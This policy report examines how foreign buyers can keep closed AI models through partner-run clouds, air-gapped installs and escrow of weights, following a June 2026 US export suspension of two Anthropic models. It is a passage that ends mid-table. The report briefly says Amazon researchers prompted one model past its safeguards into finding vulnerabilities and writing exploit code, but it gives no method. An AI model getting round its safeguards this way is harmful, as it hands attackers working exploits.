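# Keeping Closed AI Models Abroad: Air-Gapped Deployment and Escrow of Model Weights

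## Model weights and the ways access to them can be cut

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, a developer runs large amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly makes small adjustments to each number until the outputs are good. The weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone who has those files, the software to run them and enough hardware can use the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, refers to billions of numbers, but the largest models now exceed that scale. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*. At one byte per number, that comes to 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Running the model, though, requires holding all those numbers in the fast memory of many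 specialised chips at once, which makes using a copy much more expensive than making one.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download and run its weights, subject to a licence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their strongest models. Customers use these closed models over a network, usually through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request, and the vendor's computers run the trained model (a process called inference) and return an answer. Rozenshtein notes that the weights never leave the vendor's servers.

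Vendors have good reasons to keep model weights on their own servers. A leaked file would let a rival sell the product of a training run it never paid for, and few customers own the hardware to run the largest models. Safety is another reason, because many of the controls on a powerful model sit outside the weights. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous, and a later analysis of usage for patterns of misuse. A vendor that runs the servers can tighten such a filter overnight, but it can stop serving the model just as quickly.

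When a copy of the model weights is kept in the customer's own building, requests travel over the customer's own cables, and closing an account in California does not stop the machine. The vendor and its government can still put pressure on the customer by withholding updates, refusing a decryption key, ending the licence or forbidding technicians to help. The customer also has to provide the chips, electricity and staff, and guard the weights, which are an attractive target for theft.

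In this report, custody means physical possession of a copy of the weights, whether or not the holder has the key to decrypt them, or the right and skill to run them. An air gap is the absence of any connection between a network and the outside world. A model behind one runs on machines that cannot reach the vendor or the internet, and staff bring in new versions on physical media. A model can also run on the customer's premises without an air gap, but it may then still need a connection to the vendor for updates or for permission to start. Escrow is the deposit of an asset with a neutral third party, who must hand it to a named beneficiary when agreed events occur, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. Software buyers use it for source code. With model weights in escrow, the customer would have no copy on its premises until the third party released the deposit.

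### The June 2026 suspension

These arrangements used to interest mainly military and intelligence buyers, but in June 2026 the US government gave other buyers a reason to consider them.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter immediately required the company to have a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

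The order did not require Anthropic to cut off American customers, but it took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers. The versions that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell through their clouds also became unavailable. Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, kept running.

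The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the flaw grave and said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic, which has a stake in the question, replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including small ones of its own, could reproduce the exploit. Whoever was right, customers in places like Paris and Ottawa lost the service over a technical dispute in which they had no say.

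The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that precede an ordinary US regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but none had been nearly as broad.

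The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" essential to national security;
- a rule that lets the department demand a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

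Neither had ever supported a licence requirement covering every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown also points out that the department had long taken the opposite view of remote access. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, its officials held that using software over the cloud is not an export so long as no technology or source code changes hands. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which rather suggests that it did not have that power already. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's authority. (The department did issue a rule on remote access in November, but BIS (2026), its export-control bureau, describes a rule about advanced chips and servers, not about models.)

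Doubt about whether export law covers remote use doesn't help a customer who wants custody of the weights. Of all the things the government might try to control, Rozenshtein considers the weights the cleanest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. Lawyers can argue over whether a question typed in Paris amounts to an export from California, but shipping the weights to Paris clearly does. A foreign buyer therefore depends on the US government's consent at delivery, and possibly afterwards, since US export law can still apply to goods once they are abroad.

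Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios saw and described in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the licence requirement only for Mythos 5, and only for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". More than 100 companies and institutions qualified, according to DW, and all were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide, while access to Mythos 5 for foreign partners was still under discussion with the government. The department kept its power to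 withdraw access again, as Axios noted the next day in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

For most users, the outage lasted under three weeks. It affected two models that had been on the market for three days, and older ones from the same vendor still worked. The disruption was mild, but it alarmed allied governments because their alliance had made so little difference.

The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". After weeks of negotiation with Anthropic, the European Union had been close to getting Mythos 5's capabilities for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Within days it lost the offer and was talking to the White House instead of the company. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, protested that Europe was "an economic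 opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). At the G7 summit in Evian that week, Narendra Modi of India called for broad access to American models. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) quotes Emmanuel Macron as saying that France would not buy models from these companies "if overnight, you can just flip the switch".

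The G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the best American models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* found that the summit produced nothing conclusive beyond general remarks about collaboration and regulation. In August, US senators raised commercial concerns about access. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) warned that customers may keep American models out of critical work and that allies may question whether US systems will be available when needed.

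### Other ways to lose a model

An order from the vendor's home government is the most dramatic way to lose access to an AI model, and currently the best documented. A customer weighing the cost of custody of the weights should also consider at least four other kinds of cutoff, because custody helps with some much more than others.

Sanctions are the closest parallel to the June case, although they target a named country or person and have affected ordinary software for years. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 following a US executive order. It also cites Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who has been under US sanctions since 2025 and no longer has access to American digital services. A court order against a vendor could have the same effect. In all these cases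 the vendor may be willing to serve the customer but not free to, so its promise to do so offers less protection. RUSI mentions one of the stronger promises, Microsoft's public commitment to European customers that it would go to court against an order to suspend its services there. Customers may still be without the service while the lawsuit runs.

Vendors can also restrict access by choice. A company can raise its prices, change its rules on acceptable use, or retire a model to free chips for a newer one. The return of Fable 5 is a small example. On most subscription plans, Anthropic included the model for only up to half of the weekly usage allowance, and only until 7 July. After that, users had to draw on usage credits. The company had also added a stricter classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more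 often during routine coding. Customers got back a somewhat different product and could not return to the old one.

Disputes over acceptable use can be more serious. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". The customer did most of the cutting off in this case, but the vendor's policy had blocked uses a government wanted, and a foreign ministry of defence would have far less leverage than the Pentagon.

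Insolvency can end access without anyone deciding to act against the customer. A vendor runs out of money and stops paying for its servers, the service ends, and whoever buys the weights from the administrators may not want to continue it. Woodward and Rogoyski write that most commercial frontier laboratories have a ratio of debt to income that few other industries would tolerate. A ten-year contract ought therefore to provide for the vendor's failure, although the ratio is far from a forecast of bankruptcy. Insolvency is the classic reason software buyers set up escrow.

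The last way to lose access is a broken connection. A cut undersea cable, a cyberattack or a war can separate a customer from a vendor that still wants to serve it. Unlike in most other cases, the customer does not need custody of the weights to guard against this. A data centre in its own country is enough, even if the vendor runs it and holds the weights, provided the service can work without contacting the vendor's systems abroad. The same data centre gives little protection against a government order. The French AI and Digital Council judges that hosting in France might give some leverage in talks with the Americans but would not stop an American company from switching off an American service. Buyers easily confuse protection against a broken connection with protection against a government order, because both are sold as "sovereign".

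### Overcharging, rationing, cutoff

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for "middle powers" (roughly, well-off countries other than the United States and China), sorts the risks of importing AI by severity. At the first level, the exporter acts like a greedy software company, gradually raising prices and dropping the full-strength model from the next year's contract. At the second level, it rations supply, as the oil cartel OPEC does. It can do this because every answer takes computing power, which the exporter may prefer to use for training its next model or serving customers at home. At the third level, it cuts off supply, as Russia has done with gas.

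Leicht sees competition as the remedy for overcharging, so a buyer should avoid commitments to one vendor and build applications that can switch models. Against rationing, the buyer should spread its demand over providers in several countries and perhaps build some data centres of its own. He thinks no importer can entirely avoid the risk of a cutoff, because an economy that ran wholly on domestic models would go broke in peacetime. He recommends secure domestic infrastructure for national-security uses, with contracts to match, and keeping a second-rank developer such as France's Mistral in business as a fallback for a group of allies.

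Custody of the weights helps almost entirely at the third level, when the vendor or its government stops the service outright and possession of the file determines whether the customer still has a model. It does little about price and may even weaken the customer's negotiating position. A ministry that has built a guarded server room around one vendor's model, and put that model through a year of security approval, is poorly placed to bargain over the renewal. Custody gives some protection against rationing, but only because the vendor cannot redirect chips that sit in the customer's basement. A customer who needs twice the capacity next year still has to find the hardware like everyone else.

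Leicht calls a full cutoff a nuclear option that would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. This is a persuasive reason to think deliberate coercion is unlikely. In the June suspension, though, officials in a hurry used the instrument they had in a dispute with an American company. The allies were bystanders, and the suspension was not obviously an attempt to coerce anyone abroad. Narrow, short and partly accidental cutoffs like that one look much more likely than deliberate ones.

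Custody also helps least against these cutoffs. Hardly any customer could have installed Fable 5 behind an air gap in the three days between its release and the letter. A ministry running an older Anthropic model on its own servers would have been about as well off that month as one using Opus 4.8 over the internet, since Opus 4.8 never stopped working. Custody secures the model a customer already has, so it would help more in a longer or wider cutoff that included older models.

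### Four questions

Vendors and custodians sell many arrangements under similar names, and a customer can physically possess the weights without having much control over them. A customer can tell these arrangements apart by asking four questions.

1. Who holds the file? If the weights sit only on the vendor's servers, the customer has a subscription, wherever those servers stand. If a custodian has them, the customer has a claim on the custodian, who is also subject to some country's courts.
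2. Who holds the key? Vendors can encrypt the weights so that they run only after a machine has proved which software it is running and received a decryption key in return. If that key comes from the vendor each time the machine restarts, the vendor can end the service by doing nothing.
3. Who has the legal right to run it? A licence can expire or lapse on breach, and an export authorisation can come with conditions. A government may decide in an emergency to run the model regardless. A bank or a hospital probably will not.
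4. Who can keep it running? Chips fail and software needs patches, and the engineers who understand the system may all work for the vendor. Even with those problems solved, the customer has a frozen copy, a model that still works but gets no new versions, while everyone else's models improve.

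## Forms of custody on sale and how they differ

Most products that promise a customer control over a foreign AI model are clouds, meaning data centres whose owners rent out computing power and software. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), surveys what five American companies sell under the label of sovereignty. It sorts the clouds of Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) into three tiers: those the American provider runs with extra controls, those a local partner runs, and those with no connection to the provider's global network.

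The tiers are a good place for a buyer to start, but much of what these clouds offer addresses an older worry, that American authorities might read a foreign customer's data. A product can do well on that problem and badly on keeping a model after a cutoff, or the reverse.

### Three tiers of cloud

In a provider-run cloud, the American company owns and operates everything, and the customer gets software controls such as a data boundary, which keeps files and processing inside a region, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while the machine processes it. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud also lets customers store their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and withdraw them at any time, after which Microsoft cannot read the data.

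That key unlocks the customer's documents, but the model's weights stay with the provider, so it doesn't protect against a cutoff, though buyers can easily assume it does. Withdrawing the key during a dispute would make the customer's own cloud data unreadable and would not restore the model. A data boundary would not have preserved anyone's access in June 2026, when the resold versions of Fable 5 stopped along with Anthropic's own. AWS and Microsoft have both promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an implicit admission that the services remain exposed to US law despite the extra controls.

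In a partner-run cloud, a company from the customer's own country operates the data centre with the American provider's technology. France has two such companies. S3NS, majority-owned by the defence group Thales, builds on Google Cloud, and Bleu, jointly owned by French telecom and IT firms, builds on Microsoft's Azure. The arrangement is meant to separate the service legally from the American provider, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when the data is stored abroad. Those authorities have much less power over a French company with French staff.

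Google Cloud Dedicated, Google's product for this tier, also provides some continuity. As Google Cloud describes it, the local partner controls the cryptographic roots of trust (the master keys on which the system's other keys depend) and builds the software from source code. The partner also reviews whatever passes between the installation and Google, so it can refuse an update. It can keep the system running for up to 12 months with no connection to Google, according to the Taiwanese news report *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026). S3NS's service has earned SecNumCloud, the French security agency's demanding qualification for clouds, and a German service is in preview.

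Twelve months is long enough to wait out a dispute like the one in June, and probably long enough to move to another system. An operator with the source code can rebuild the cloud software, but would have to repeat the training to rebuild a model's weights. Someone therefore has to deliver the weight files, and deliver them again for each new version.

AWS's European Sovereign Cloud fits the typology less neatly. It is physically separate from the rest of AWS, and only EU residents run it, but AWS owns all of it through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower than that of a partner-run cloud. This seems right, since a company can instruct its own subsidiary more easily than it can instruct an independent licensee.

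An air-gapped or disconnected cloud is a complete small cloud in the customer's own building or another secure site, run by local staff with security clearance. Products of this kind include Google Distributed Cloud, Microsoft's Sovereign Private Cloud and AWS's Top Secret regions. The buyers are mostly in defence, national security and critical infrastructure, and many installations are secret. Examples include AWS's infrastructure for British intelligence agencies and the systems that the company DNeX operates in Malaysia with Google's technology.

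The tier is broader than its name suggests. Some of these clouds are cut off only from the provider's own network, others from the internet altogether, and Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some of them are. An isolated cloud also doesn't necessarily give the customer a copy of the model. AWS runs its Top Secret regions itself, so an agency that uses one gets a very private service but doesn't hold the weights.

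### Weights on the customer's own machine, and escrow

The HAI typology leaves out two arrangements. In one, the vendor installs the weights on a computer the customer already owns, without supplying a whole cloud platform. OpenAI did this in 2025 for Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. If the vendor delivers the files unencrypted, the buyer has the fullest custody available, because its own engineers control everything from the cooling to the software that loads the model.

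It is also the hardest form to obtain, because the vendor can no longer see how people use the model and loses most of its protection against theft. A vendor might accept that for a laboratory that its own government owns and guards, but it has little reason to accept it for a foreign bank.

Escrow requires less of the vendor than air-gapped deployment, because a custodian holds the weights and the customer normally uses the model over the network. The difficulty comes when the weights are released. The customer then needs suitable hardware and people who can run the model, and has had no earlier reason to acquire either. Microsoft's promise to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland resembles escrow, but it covers software code, which cannot run a model without the weights.

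For a closed model, the five forms answer the four questions roughly like this:

| Form | Who holds the file? | Who holds the key? | Who has the right to run it? | Who can keep it running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-run cloud with extra controls | The provider | The provider or the model's developer; the customer may hold the key to its own data | The customer, while the subscription lasts | Only the provider |
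| Partner-run cloud | The local partner, once the provider delivers the model | The partner controls the cloud's master keys; the key to the weights depends on the contract | The partner under its agreement with the provider, and the customer through the partner | The partner, for up to 12 months in Google's version |
| Air-gapped cloud | The customer or its operator, on approved machines | Depends on the product; the vendor may encrypt the weights so that the customer cannot read them | The customer, under a licence and any export conditions | Local staff, until they need parts or fixes from the vendor |
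| Weights on the customer's own machine | The customer | The customer, unless the vendor delivers encrypted files | The customer, under a licence and any export conditions | The customer's engineers |
| Escrow | The custodian | The custodian, or someone the agreement names | The customer, but only after release | Whoever the customer has prepared in advance |

Sales material is least helpful on the keys because vendors write at length about who can read the customer's data and much less about who can lock the model.

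### What the vendors sell at the end of 2026

Google has the best-documented offer for a closed model. In April 2025 it announced that it would bring its Gemini models to Google Distributed Cloud (Shirodkar, 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*). The US government had already authorised the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud for Secret and Top Secret work. The air-gapped version of Gemini went on general sale on 27 August 2025, while a version connected to Google entered preview.

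SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) lists five early customers, all from outside the United States. Three are Singaporean agencies: the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, GovTech, and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which develops technology for public safety. The other two are the Japanese telecoms company KDDI and Liquid C2, which sells cloud services in Africa. The list does not separate users of the air-gapped version from users of the connected one, but it shows that Google will put a closed American model on site for foreign public bodies. These customers said they bought it for local compliance and control of their data, so any protection they gained against a cutoff was a by-product.

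The difference between the two versions matters a great deal for continuity. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies and needs no outside connection for management. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity", and billing also happens on site. The quoted phrase refers to the network, not to how long the customer may use the model. In the connected version, Google manages the software over its lifetime, so the arrangement is closer to a subscription that runs on the customer's premises.

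Google is inconsistent about who owns the machines in the connected version. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) says it runs on "your own hardware", while Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* specifies dedicated hardware that Google manages. Both could be true if the customer buys a certified machine and Google administers it, but the contract should settle the point. The documentation also explains how to protect the model's weights with confidential computing and remote attestation, in which the hardware provides proof of what software it is running. The customer may therefore own the disk that holds Gemini without being able to read the weights.

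Connected infrastructure starts at $35 a month for each virtual processor, with a minimum of 96 per site, or $3,360 a month. That price covers managed capacity for ordinary software and is a poor guide to the cost of running a large model, which needs much more expensive chips. Google quotes prices for the air-gapped version individually.

Buyers should also check which Gemini model they are getting. In August 2025 the platform offered both Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more capable 2.5 Pro. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the model made generally available on the air-gapped platform in October 2026 was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's faster and lighter line. The same update extended support to open-weight models, including Mistral's and Google's Gemma family. That may be the more valuable addition for a buyer worried about a cutoff, because if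 the right to use Gemini lapses, the same chips can run a model whose licence does not depend on a yearly renewal.

In November 2026 Google said it would also bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, which would put a leading closed model inside a partner-run cloud. 葉 reports no launch date. Google has warned its partners that adding Gemini will need separate approval in places with strict rules, such as France, and that they must not promise customers that existing qualifications will carry over. The 12 months of disconnected running is a specification for the cloud platform, which doesn't yet include Gemini, so buyers will have to ask whether it covers the model too. If it does, the plan could reach many countries, because Google already works with local operating partners in Germany, Spain, Italy, Belgium, Luxembourg, Saudi Arabia and Japan (Google Cloud, 2025).

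Microsoft's range is wide, and its offers are easy to confuse. It has announced disconnected operation for Azure Local, its cloud software for customers' own sites, and the general release of Microsoft 365 Local, a version of its office services for private clouds. In the same announcement, it promised that its AI assistant, Copilot, would process requests inside 15 countries by the end of 2026. Microsoft still runs Copilot even where it processes requests in the customer's own country, such as Switzerland, and only the disconnected product is meant to keep working if the connection to Microsoft is lost.

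Microsoft offers Foundry Local for running AI on local hardware. It started in 2025 with open-weight models such as Microsoft's own Phi, which doesn't establish that the closed OpenAI models Microsoft resells through Azure can run locally too. If a customer wants one of those in a Sovereign Private Cloud, the contract should name the exact model and version and state that it runs without a connection.

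AWS also sells several similar-sounding products. Since December 2025 it has offered AI Factories, in which it installs and runs its own equipment inside the customer's data centre. The customer provides the building and Amazon provides the cloud, so keeping it running depends on Amazon much as it does in an ordinary AWS region. Whether a particular closed model is included depends on the model's developer as well as on Amazon. Nvidia uses the same name for a different product, a ready-made AI data centre that it has sold or supported in 25 countries and pairs with open-weight models.

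AWS added Google's Gemma 4 to its European Sovereign Cloud in September 2026. 최 (2026) reports in *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* that it was the first open-weight model family offered there. Amazon processes every request on its machines in Brandenburg and sends none to other regions. A customer who lost this service could download Gemma 4 under its permissive licence and run it elsewhere, but would need hardware and would have to rebuild the connections to its own systems. A customer who lost access to a closed model in the same data centre could not do this, because the weights would not be available to download.

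OpenAI takes a different approach from the cloud companies. Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, it offers governments local data centres and versions of its products adapted to their languages and public services. By June 2026 Meinhardt and colleagues had counted 18 such initiatives, about half tied to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. They conclude that the company sells access to AI rather than ownership, and customers cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. OpenAI is fairly open about this, arguing that most countries cannot realistically have a top model of their own and should aim for access that suits them.

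A Stargate site in the user's own country would keep requests off undersea cables, but OpenAI could still switch off the model. Such a site is also not certain to be built, as OpenAI shelved its British Stargate project and has distanced itself from another in Norway.

Anthropic sells access to its models mainly through its own API and the big clouds, and it keeps adding sales channels. In October 2026 Google Cloud began offering a version of Claude that Anthropic itself operates, and put OpenAI's models into private preview (Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026)). A buyer may find the single bill convenient, but it gets no more custody of the models than it would by subscribing through another seller.

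Cohere of Canada and Mistral of France have made private deployment a much larger part of their business. Both sell companies the right to run models on servers the customer controls, and both have published the weights of many of their models, in some cases for non-commercial use only. When the weights are already public, the customer is paying for permission and support, and the vendor cannot take the weights back. Moving to either company also changes which government could order a cutoff. Cohere is now combining with the German developer Aleph Alpha and markets the combination as an alternative to the large American companies. A European ministry may well prefer to depend on Canada rather than the United States, but it would still depend on a foreign government and very probably on American chips.

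### Testing an "on-premises" claim

The term "on-premises" does not always make clear whose premises are meant. Cirrascale, an American hosting company, has resold Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud since April 2026, in connected and air-gapped versions. It tells customers that the models "run inside your environment", but also says on the same page that Gemini runs "inside Cirrascale infrastructure". TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026) describes customers as running the models in their own infrastructure in Cirrascale's data centres.

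This arrangement may be adequate for an American hospital that wants its records off the public cloud. A foreign buyer, however, would depend on two American companies instead of one, and would need Cirrascale's cooperation to reach the machine. The brochure is not enough to establish who controls the machine, so it is worth asking for the server's street address and the name of whoever controls physical access to it.

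Software agents can also cause confusion, because a customer can run one on its own computers without holding the model it uses. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are programming agents whose software can run on the customer's computers, where it reads files, executes commands and keeps logs. At each step, though, the software sends text to a model, which normally runs on the vendor's servers or in a cloud, and waits for the reply. Keeping the agent's software on-premises can matter to the security department, but the customer has custody of the model only if the weights are on-premises too. Otherwise, a self-hosted Claude Code session, or Codex on a company's Dell servers, can stop working as soon as the vendor closes the account.

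Some products do run entirely on site but carry only open-weight models. Google makes Gemini, which is closed, and Gemma, which anyone can download. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, so a reseller can truthfully advertise OpenAI models on an isolated machine without having any version of the company's flagship. Such a system will be the sensible choice for many uses, but the customer should know that it is paying for hardware, integration and support, since the model itself is free to download.

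Customers can catch most of these cases by testing the system before they accept it. They disconnect it from every outside network, switch it off, start it again and ask the model a question. The restart matters because a running machine may already hold a decryption key that it would have to fetch again after losing power. A vendor that sells continuity should be willing to write this test into the contract and to let the machine stay disconnected for a few weeks, in case a licence check runs only once a month.

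### The charge of "sovereignty washing"

Critics accuse companies of "sovereignty washing" when they market products as sovereign but leave the buyer as dependent as any other customer. Meinhardt and colleagues accept that many of these products improve a country's control over its data and infrastructure, and that some have given local developers their first access to advanced chips. But they argue that the products mostly change the form of a country's dependence on American companies, and sometimes deepen it. A government that builds its systems around one provider's cloud, chips and models will find it expensive to switch, and the most viable alternatives are also American. The customer also remains subject to commercial contracts and US export controls.

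Buying from smaller suppliers outside the United States does not remove foreign dependence. Every company in the HAI survey that advertised sovereign AI relied on foreign inputs such as Nvidia's chips, Taiwanese manufacturing, Microsoft's cloud or another laboratory's model. Meinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend that governments stop aiming for full independence and choose which dependencies to accept. They favour open-weight models as one way to reduce dependence on model suppliers, but note that these models also need chips and data centres.

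The vendors reply mainly with governance and contracts. Microsoft has set up a board of European nationals to oversee its European data centres under European law, and says it has written its resilience commitments into all relevant government contracts. Google has similar boards, according to Google Cloud's *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world*. Marianne Janik, Google's vice-president for northern Europe, says putting Gemini in Google Cloud Dedicated means customers don't have to choose between the most advanced AI and control over it.

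A European board offers weaker protection than a commitment in a government contract. Its directors can refuse to carry out an instruction in Frankfurt, which could matter a lot to a customer whose files are there. But they cannot produce the next version of a model, and if the model runs on the developer's servers in the United States, they have no instruction to refuse. With a contractual commitment, the customer can sue if the vendor breaks it, though a court may excuse a vendor that was obeying its own government.

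Google's argument is better, at least for products that a local operator or the customer can run alone. These products do rearrange dependence, as the critics say, but they can leave the customer considerably better off. A ministry with a working air-gapped model needs the vendor only for new versions and spare parts, while a ministry with a subscription needs the vendor's consent every time an official types a question. The critics have a stronger case against products in the other tiers, which sellers describe with the same word even though they offer much less independence.

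### Matching the form to the risk

A hospital or ordinary company that mainly wants to keep foreign authorities away from its records can probably use a provider-run cloud and its own encryption keys, or a partner-run cloud if the records are especially sensitive. It doesn't need custody of a closed model for that purpose, and sovereign versions of the cloud cost more and are harder to run than the standard one. If it also wants to keep working when its service is cut off, a tested open-weight model on rented local hardware will usually be cheaper than an air-gapped installation, but the quality will be somewhat lower.

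For an electricity grid or a port, the more likely problem is a lost connection. A partner-run cloud that can run without an outside connection for 12 months suits this well, but until Gemini is available on Google's version, the grid or port operator will have to plan around the models the partner already runs there.

A defence ministry or intelligence service that must be able to keep using a closed model even if the vendor's government orders it cut off needs the weights on its own site, either in an air-gapped cloud or installed on its own machine. Google's air-gapped product is the clearest existing example a foreign agency can cite in a negotiation. The buyer should insist on having an open-weight model on the same hardware from the first day, and try to take delivery well before any crisis, while export authorisation is still routine.

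Escrow suits a customer that fears the vendor's bankruptcy more than the vendor's government, since an insolvent company's administrators may release a file that an export authority would withhold. It protects poorly against an order like the one of June 2026 if the custodian is in the United States, because releasing the file to a foreign beneficiary would itself be an export. Placing the deposit abroad in advance allows that export to happen at a calmer time, but it still needs the US government's consent.

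## Installing and running a closed model behind an air gap

Installing a closed model behind an air gap is much like setting up any other large server system, except that nothing from the vendor can arrive over a network. Someone has to size the hardware, carry in the weights, check that the files are intact, install the software that runs them and give users access to the model. After that, someone has to carry every update and every request for help across the gap by hand.

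Vendors publish little about how air-gapped installations go in practice. The fullest public account of a delivery describes OpenAI's installation at Los Alamos. Google has published the most useful technical instructions, although they cover its cloud platform in much more detail than Gemini.

### The Los Alamos delivery

On 30 January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install one of OpenAI's o-series models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on its Venado supercomputer. Venado would then move to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three main nuclear weapons laboratories, would share it. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) identifies the model only as "o1 or another o-series model" and says the company would work with Microsoft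 to deploy it.

Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026, reports that OpenAI delivered the weights of its o3 model in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. The precautions were presumably meant mainly to prevent theft.

Accounts differ on when Venado moved to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published on 8 May, describes the move as under way, while Vox dates it to August. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that o3 was running on the machine, which had moved "earlier this year". If Vox is right, o3 ran on Venado for about three months before the move. This order would make sense for any customer, because the vendor's engineers can fix early problems while they still have fairly easy access.

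Scientists at the three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, much like any chatbot. Their work on Venado includes studying how plutonium ages and finding safeguards against biological threats. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

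The move also disrupted unclassified research, because several projects that had been using Venado lost access to it when it changed networks. According to Vox, this is a big reason for two new machines, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) presented the plans for both in July. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build them with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. A ministry that puts its only AI server behind an air gap will have the same problem on a smaller scale, since staff who work on open networks will need another system.

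OpenAI kept a role after delivery, promising a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. It did not explain who decides in such a review, or whether the company can refuse a use once the weights are on site.

The Los Alamos deployment shows that a vendor will hand over the weights of a leading closed model on physical media, at least to its own government. It is harder to judge how much continued access the laboratory secured, because the laboratory, OpenAI and Vox do not say whether the files were encrypted, how long the laboratory may keep them, who repairs the serving software, or whether a newer model has followed o3. A foreign buyer citing Los Alamos as a precedent would need to negotiate each of those points from scratch.

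### Sizing the hardware

The weights have to fit in the fast memory of the accelerators, the chips that run the model. The following calculation illustrates this but doesn't describe any particular closed model.

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At 8 bits each, they take up about one terabyte. A server with eight accelerators of 192 gigabytes each has 1.536 terabytes of fast memory, so the model fits on one server with about half a terabyte to spare. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up two terabytes, and the customer needs two servers. Using fewer bits reduces the hardware needed, but it also makes the arithmetic less precise, which can reduce the quality of the model's output somewhat.

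The same calculation works for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3:

| Model | Bits per parameter | Size of weights | Fewest eight-accelerator servers | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
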